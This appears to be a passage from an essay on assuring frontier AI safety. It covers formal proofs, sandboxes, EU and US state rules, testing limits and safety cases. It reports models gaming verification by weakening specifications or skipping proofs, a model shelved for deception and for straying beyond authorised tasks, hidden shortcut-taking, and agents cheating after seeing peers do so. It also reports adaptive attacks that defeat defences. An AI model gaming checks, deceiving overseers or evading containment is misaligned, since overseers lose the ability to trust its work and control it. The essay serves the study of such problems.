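Critics reply that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody has a symbolic description of the world accurate enough for the threats that matter most. Proving an arbitrary DNA sequence harmless would require modeling its effects on a human body over years and knowing the body's state at the start, and proving that a chatbot never misleads anyone would require modeling its readers.

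Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and give three answers. One is that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for *n* steps stays safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

With ε at one in 10,000, the formula gives 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. The formula is correct, but someone has to supply a value for ε. Assessors face the same difficulty with θ, the probability that software has no relevant fault. It is worse here because the model has to cover people and economies as well as a reactor or a train.

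Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI must predict the world well to carry out dangerous plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict only the route it takes, while a proof must cover every possible route. The AI's predictions might also exist only inside a network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict, particularly in models of human behaviour. They suggest a model that lets a person take any action within a broad set, with safety proved for every action. Such a model is conservative in DO-333's sense, so less can be proved. For example, if the model lets a reader do anything with a chatbot's answer, hardly any useful answer can be proved harmless.

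Proponents also argue that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best point, because a regulator can challenge a written assumption about a sensor or a user, whereas the assumptions behind a set of tests often go unstated.

Some of the proposals also need far less modelling than the critics suppose. A DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence that lacks a valid digital signature from an approved organisation. Engineers can state that rule exactly and prove that the machine's software follows it, without simulating the human body. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences to sign, because the proof would not establish which ones are safe.

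The distinction also applies to purely digital systems. Engineers can prove that attackers cannot break into a server, though this is difficult and requires a model of that server. Proving that an AI agent with internet access will never damage anyone else's server is infeasible, because it would require models of all the servers the agent might reach, including bugs that nobody has discovered.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

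Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this approach to the AI safety frameworks they examined, which relied on weaker methods such as red-teaming. But they find that it includes only three of the eight steps in traditional safety engineering: describing the environment, setting safety requirements, and verification. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation, and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most important steps and the most likely to fail.

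MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, shows why a safety proof depends on its world model. If the model had assumed that sensors always gave accurate readings, the verifier could have produced a correct proof for an aircraft that might crash when a sensor failed.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification. That requirement assumes a good hazard analysis but doesn't include a method for doing one. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the missing steps may be implicit, but they want them made explicit because engineers often get them wrong.

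General-purpose models make the early steps even harder, because a company that trains one does not know whether a customer will use it to answer letters or to operate a pump. The developer of each application therefore has to analyse the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to those developers.

### How the British programme changed

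Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since 2024 in a £59 million programme first directed by David Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to use frontier AI in areas such as energy and clinical trials, behind a "gatekeeper" that would apply mathematical safety guarantees. It hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

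The programme has since moved away from that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every recent frontier model had been more capable than expected. ARIA therefore stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, since general models would soon have many of the same abilities. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme and was also one of the 17 authors, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

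The programme's results so far are mostly groundwork. According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA is also developing an open-source toolkit for proofs and funding eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027. The original plan was to make the AI itself safe, but in the cybersecurity projects AI mainly helps to write proofs about other software.

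The programme also still uses testing. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for proposals behind the cybersecurity projects, sets out eight-week cycles in which a team spends six weeks building and proving a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the final week is for review. ARIA includes testing for reasons that would be familiar to a Common Criteria evaluator, namely that the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real attack, and an assumption may fail in use.

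### Proofs have become cheap

For decades, the effort involved was reason enough not to require such proofs. ARIA estimates that proving the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years, and CompCert six. AI has changed this quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. According to ARIA's summary, the models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for proof), 44% in Verus (a proof tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean.

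Larger proofs followed in 2026. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). CryptoProver had already shown that proving a cryptographic library could cost a few hundred dollars once people had supplied the main contracts.

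Proofs that take little effort to produce also let researchers measure how much tests miss. *SWE-Proof* (2026) adds formal specifications and machine-checked proofs to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks used to compare AI agents. About a quarter of the agents' solutions that passed every hidden test were flawed. This is strong evidence against approving AI-written code on tests alone, at least when the tests are no more thorough than these. But *SWE-Proof* derived its specifications from solutions already known to be correct, which a developer starting a new project would not have.

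### The specification is still the hard part

Mathematicians can accept the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading all of it. They have to check that the final theorem and the definitions it uses match what Riemann conjectured in 1859, and the computer checks the rest. Safety requirements for AI systems rarely have an agreed statement against which people could check a theorem.

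A weak statement can make the proof trivial, and AI systems have exploited this. In the vericoding experiments, some models changed a postcondition to "true". For the stopping-distance function, this would replace "the result equals *v*²" with a condition that every result meets, so a function that always returned zero would pass. Other models made the checker assume something false, from which any conclusion follows, or used a Lean command that skips the proof. The researchers then rejected these commands and blocked changes to the specification.

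Those defences work when a person has written the specification and the AI only has to meet it. If the AI also writes the specification, there is no human-written original to protect, and the mistakes may be unintentional. *LiveFMBench* (2026) found that models and agents still fail to produce correct formal specifications even under favourable conditions. Typical errors include writing an incomplete precondition or omitting a statement of what a function must leave unchanged. Without that statement, a proof would not detect the code that erases the train's fault log at a speed of 73.

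AI has helped less with specifications than with proofs because a specification has no equivalent of the proof checker. When a proof is wrong, the checker rejects it at once and the AI can try again, thousands of times if necessary. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that the usual tools establish whether a program meets its specification, but can barely assess whether the specification captures what people meant. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests agents on turning ordinary language into formal specifications, starts from the same problem. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs in the British programme, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine those most carefully.

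AI can help with that examination. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise a draft specification, or to find cases where two drafts give different answers. For example, an engineer shown a train on wet leaves could see at once that the stopping-distance contract was too simple. But a person still has to recognise the right answer, and comparing two drafts will not reveal the problem if both omit wet leaves.

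### Behaviour, software and hardware

How much a regulator could require depends on what must be proved. The hardest thing to prove is how a frontier model will behave in general, and no such proof is feasible now. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Stating this rule formally would require a detailed model of the world, because whether advice causes harm depends on facts far beyond the conversation. A rule against advice that the model "believes" to be harmful would avoid this problem, but it would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. Proofs about small networks, such as those for ACAS Xu, do not help much, because each requirement in them could be written as a range of numbers.

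Some individual outputs are easier to verify than the AI itself. If an AI writes a program or a schedule for a power grid, engineers can check that output against a formal specification, however the AI produced it. The guarantee covers only that output, not what the AI does next.

The software around a model is the most promising target. Take a sandbox, a restricted environment for running an AI agent, with the following rule:

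every process that the agent controls can send data only to addresses on the approved list.

Engineers can prove that a sandbox restricts every process an AI agent runs by showing that the restriction holds when the sandbox starts and that every operation preserves it. If the agent can start a new process without the restriction, the proof fails at that operation. The same method suits access control, where the rule might be that nobody can copy a model's weights without valid credentials, and update systems, where it might be that a computer installs only updates signed with the developer's key. Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which proved components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, among them a crewed helicopter.

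These proofs would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, since the password is valid, or an agent that uses an approved email service to deceive someone. ARIA excludes deception, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical leaks from the intended scope of its cybersecurity proofs. It estimates that attacks that don't rely on phishing, other deception or a compromised supplier account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even perfect software would therefore leave most of that cost. But engineers can list these gaps in advance and defend against them in other ways, which nobody can yet do for the model's behaviour.

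Hardware lies between the other two. Tegmark and Omohundro note that chip designers have routinely used automated provers since about 2000, so proofs about a chip's logic are feasible. Proofs about the physical chip are much harder. ARIA says the documents describing what a processor's instructions do often run to hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, with ambiguities that are noticed only when two manufacturers' chips behave differently. Spectre and EUCLEAK both exploited timing, which the usual descriptions leave out.

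Proposals for chips that work only in permitted countries, or that a regulator can switch off remotely, face both problems. Engineers could prove that the chip's logic halts its work when the location signal is wrong. But the proof would take the signal as given, much as the stopping-distance proof took the speed, and an owner might be able to fake the signal. Engineers are no closer to proving that a chip resists tampering, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list formal models of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

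Weak hardware guarantees also limit what a regulator can do with a proof about software. As Ammann points out, anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in question. A company could submit a proved sandbox for approval and run a different version in its data centre. Until hardware can reliably report which program is running, a regulator would have to check by inspection.

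## What frontier AI rules accept as evidence now

Since nobody can prove how a frontier model will behave in general, regulators must rely on other evidence. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have rules about what that evidence must be. None of them has a certifier like the FAA, which must be satisfied before an aircraft can carry passengers. The developer decides whether its evidence is good enough to release a model, and the authorities can penalise the developer later if it broke the rules.

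### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how they can do this, and companies may sign it voluntarily. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission's AI Office can enforce the Act's rules on new models from 2026 and on older ones from 2027.

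Signatories must always consider four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability and the safeguards a model in each tier would need. It then tests the model, estimates the risk, adds a safety margin, and may release the model only if it judges the result acceptable. The estimate can be a description such as "moderate" instead of a number.

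The rules for the tests are more demanding. Results must be repeatable and informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. Testers must get the best performance they can from the model, using at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it, much as Common Criteria evaluators match an attacker's potential. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days of testing enough for most risks. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

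That exemption resembles the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX as a new version of an older aircraft. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on some quick benchmarks, but the developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. The code doesn't prevent each new model from becoming the reference for the next, so small increases could add up.

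The developer explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Describing these conditions is valuable because it makes the developer write down its assumptions. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market, and the developer can send the full version up to 15 working days later if it sends a shorter one first. The AI Office may therefore read the full report after the public has started using the model.

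CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The chapter still lets each developer choose how much risk is acceptable, provided it does so in advance.

Proof comes up only indirectly in the code. One of its eight examples of possible safeguards is "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour". The code doesn't specify any test that such a guarantee could replace. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal with 16 others.

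The code doesn't mention proof for the software around the model, where proof would be most feasible. To stop a model from copying itself out of the company's computers, developers must run it in a sandbox and have attackers test their security. The code describes one kind of attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A proof that the sandbox restricts every process would be useful evidence, but the code gives developers no specific credit for it.

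### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York's lawmakers then replaced much of their bill with text similar to SB 53's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), and Illinois followed the same pattern.

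The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to describe and justify the redactions.

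The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition sets the size of the harm but not how unlikely it has to be. Aviation sets that figure at one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, while the state laws describe the risk only as "foreseeable and material".

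In California, the Office of Emergency Services sets up the system for reporting incidents and catastrophic risk assessments, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*, and the Attorney General can seek penalties. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write further rules and ask for more information, so it could become stricter about evidence. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

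New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and contains no safety evidence.

Illinois went further by requiring independent audits, which lawmakers had dropped from the New York bill. Earlier Californian proposals had also included them, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must publish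 a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The company being checked chooses and pays the checker, as with Common Criteria laboratories. Illinois limits this conflict of interest by forbidding either party to have a financial interest in the other and by banning any payment that depends on the result.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audits as a move from disclosure to verification. That is right in the narrow engineering sense of verification, which means checking that something meets its requirements. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, but doesn't have to decide whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. A company with a lax threshold could therefore pass by following it faithfully, just as the software on the 737 MAX met its requirements.

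| Rules | Main evidence | Who judges it | How safe is safe enough | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Tests by the developer and outsiders; a reasoned report | The developer, then the AI Office | The developer's own criteria, set in advance, with a safety margin | Indirectly, as an optional safeguard |
| California SB 53 | Published framework; summaries of assessments | The developer; the Attorney General can seek penalties | No standard beyond the developer's framework | Not mentioned |
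| New York RAISE Act | As in California | The developer; a state office reviews incidents; the Attorney General can sue | As in California | Not mentioned |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The developer; the auditor judges compliance; the Attorney General can sue | As in California | Not mentioned |

DO-178C gives a certifier a list of objectives to check. The state laws give the developer a list of subjects to write about.

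### A release that tests stopped

Developers rely on two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model could help someone do, such as break into a network. Alignment tests check whether the model behaves as its developers intend, for example by staying within the task and not deceiving them. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links the capability tests to decisions. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have safeguards during development. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board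 committee oversees their decision. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies this process to the Californian and European rules.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the results of internal safety tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

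This is good evidence that alignment tests can find problems serious enough to stop a release, even when stopping is expensive. It's weaker evidence about the models that pass, because they may behave differently in situations nobody tested. One clear case of deception, even in an artificial test, shows that a model can deceive, just as one counterexample disproves a conjecture.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In general, a pass after a failure needs careful reading, because the developer may have trained the model until the problem no longer showed up in the same tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes how this can go wrong, using a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which looked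 like progress, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

OpenAI has since added safety cases, which it still judges itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company described them as evidence-based arguments for safety and said that a model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The change followed an 11-day pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Reviewing internal use makes sense because a model can do damage before any customer sees it.

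### What carries over from aircraft testing

As with aircraft software, testing the finished product runs all the parts together, here the model, its filters and the tools it can use. But AI testing lacks most of what makes a passed test informative in avionics.

Avionics engineers test against written requirements for a known aircraft with known sensors, whereas a general-purpose model accepts almost any text and people keep finding new uses for it. If 10,000 test conversations, chosen to resemble real use, produce no dangerous answer, the 3/*T* rule supports an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate of dangerous answers. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day, that rate would allow up to about 30,000 dangerous answers daily. Nobody knows how closely the test conversations resemble next year's real ones.

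Tests of one model can also miss how models behave when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that rarely cheated on tasks when working alone, but 94% of them cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

AI models also change quickly. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. Airbus could return thousands of A320s to an earlier version of one computer's software because it knew exactly which version each aircraft carried. AI developers can track versions too, but when they retrain a model they can't tell which behaviours the new weights have changed, so in principle every earlier result is in doubt.

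Careful experiments lag behind the development of new models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is much better evidence than a written quiz because it measures what people can do in practice. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, when developers were already working on newer ones.

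A test score can depend as much on the setup as on the model. According to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. If the standard run had been a safety test for a dangerous skill, it would have understated what the model could do. The European code requires tests to draw out the model's best performance for this reason.

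The text that models learn from may also include test questions and their answers. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks used in *SWE-Proof*, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. Avionics software doesn't learn from its tests, so a developer can reuse them for decades.

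Users may also be hostile, which makes passport chips a better comparison than aircraft. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against attempts to make models misbehave. The original tests had used existing attacks, and most had found that these almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

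A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test, a problem that aircraft software doesn't have.

Avionics practice is a good guide to interpreting a failed test of an AI system but a poor guide to interpreting a passed one. A passed test is most informative for a narrow product with fixed tools and a restricted set of users, where the tests can resemble the use, and least informative for a general release.

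### Safety cases and their critics

A developer with mixed test results, a monitoring system and proofs about its sandbox needs a way to combine them. Many safety engineers, including Bloomfield and Rushby, recommend a safety case, which Britain's nuclear and military regulators already use.

AI researchers have taken up the idea of safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that companies and governments could use them to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. One attraction is that the developer has to explain why its evidence is sufficient, so the regulator doesn't have to prescribe tests that will soon be out of date. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute explained in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) that the institute would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any at the time. A sketch can be useful even if it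 fails, because it shows which evidence is missing.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments a developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be able to, but the controls around it would prevent one.
- It could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to cause harm.
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

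Capability tests support the first argument, which becomes unavailable as models improve. Proof is most useful for the second. Suppose a company claims that an agent cannot send a model's weights out of the company's data centre. The company could offer a proof that the sandbox blocks every address not on an approved list, an inspection showing that the data centre runs the proved version, and a report from attackers who tried to get data out through the approved addresses. A reviewer can then see which parts of the argument to question, such as how careful the inspection was.

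Critics reply that engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson attributed this to confirmation bias in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that most papers on safety cases explain how to write one, and hardly any test whether doing so makes a system safer.

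Her main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire in flight over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that competent work would have revealed the danger. Instead, the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% or so unclassified, but the safety case was still accepted.

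More careful documents can also contain bad reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) collected faulty arguments from real safety cases, including conclusions that the evidence didn't support. AI developers will be at least as prone to these errors, because they understand their systems less well and are often writing with a competitor's release a few weeks away.

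Supporters of safety cases accept much of the criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to record and answer each "defeater", a specific reason why a step in the argument might be wrong. A company could also pay a separate team to write the case against release. Both precautions are sensible and bring safety cases closer to what Leveson wants, although people can fill in a list of doubts as mechanically as a list of hazards.

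The stronger protection is an independent reviewer who can refuse approval. At Sizewell B, the operator could not use its software until the nuclear inspectorate accepted the safety case. None of the four sets of rules gives any authority that power over a frontier model. The nearest equivalent is the European report, which the AI Office may not receive until the day of release.
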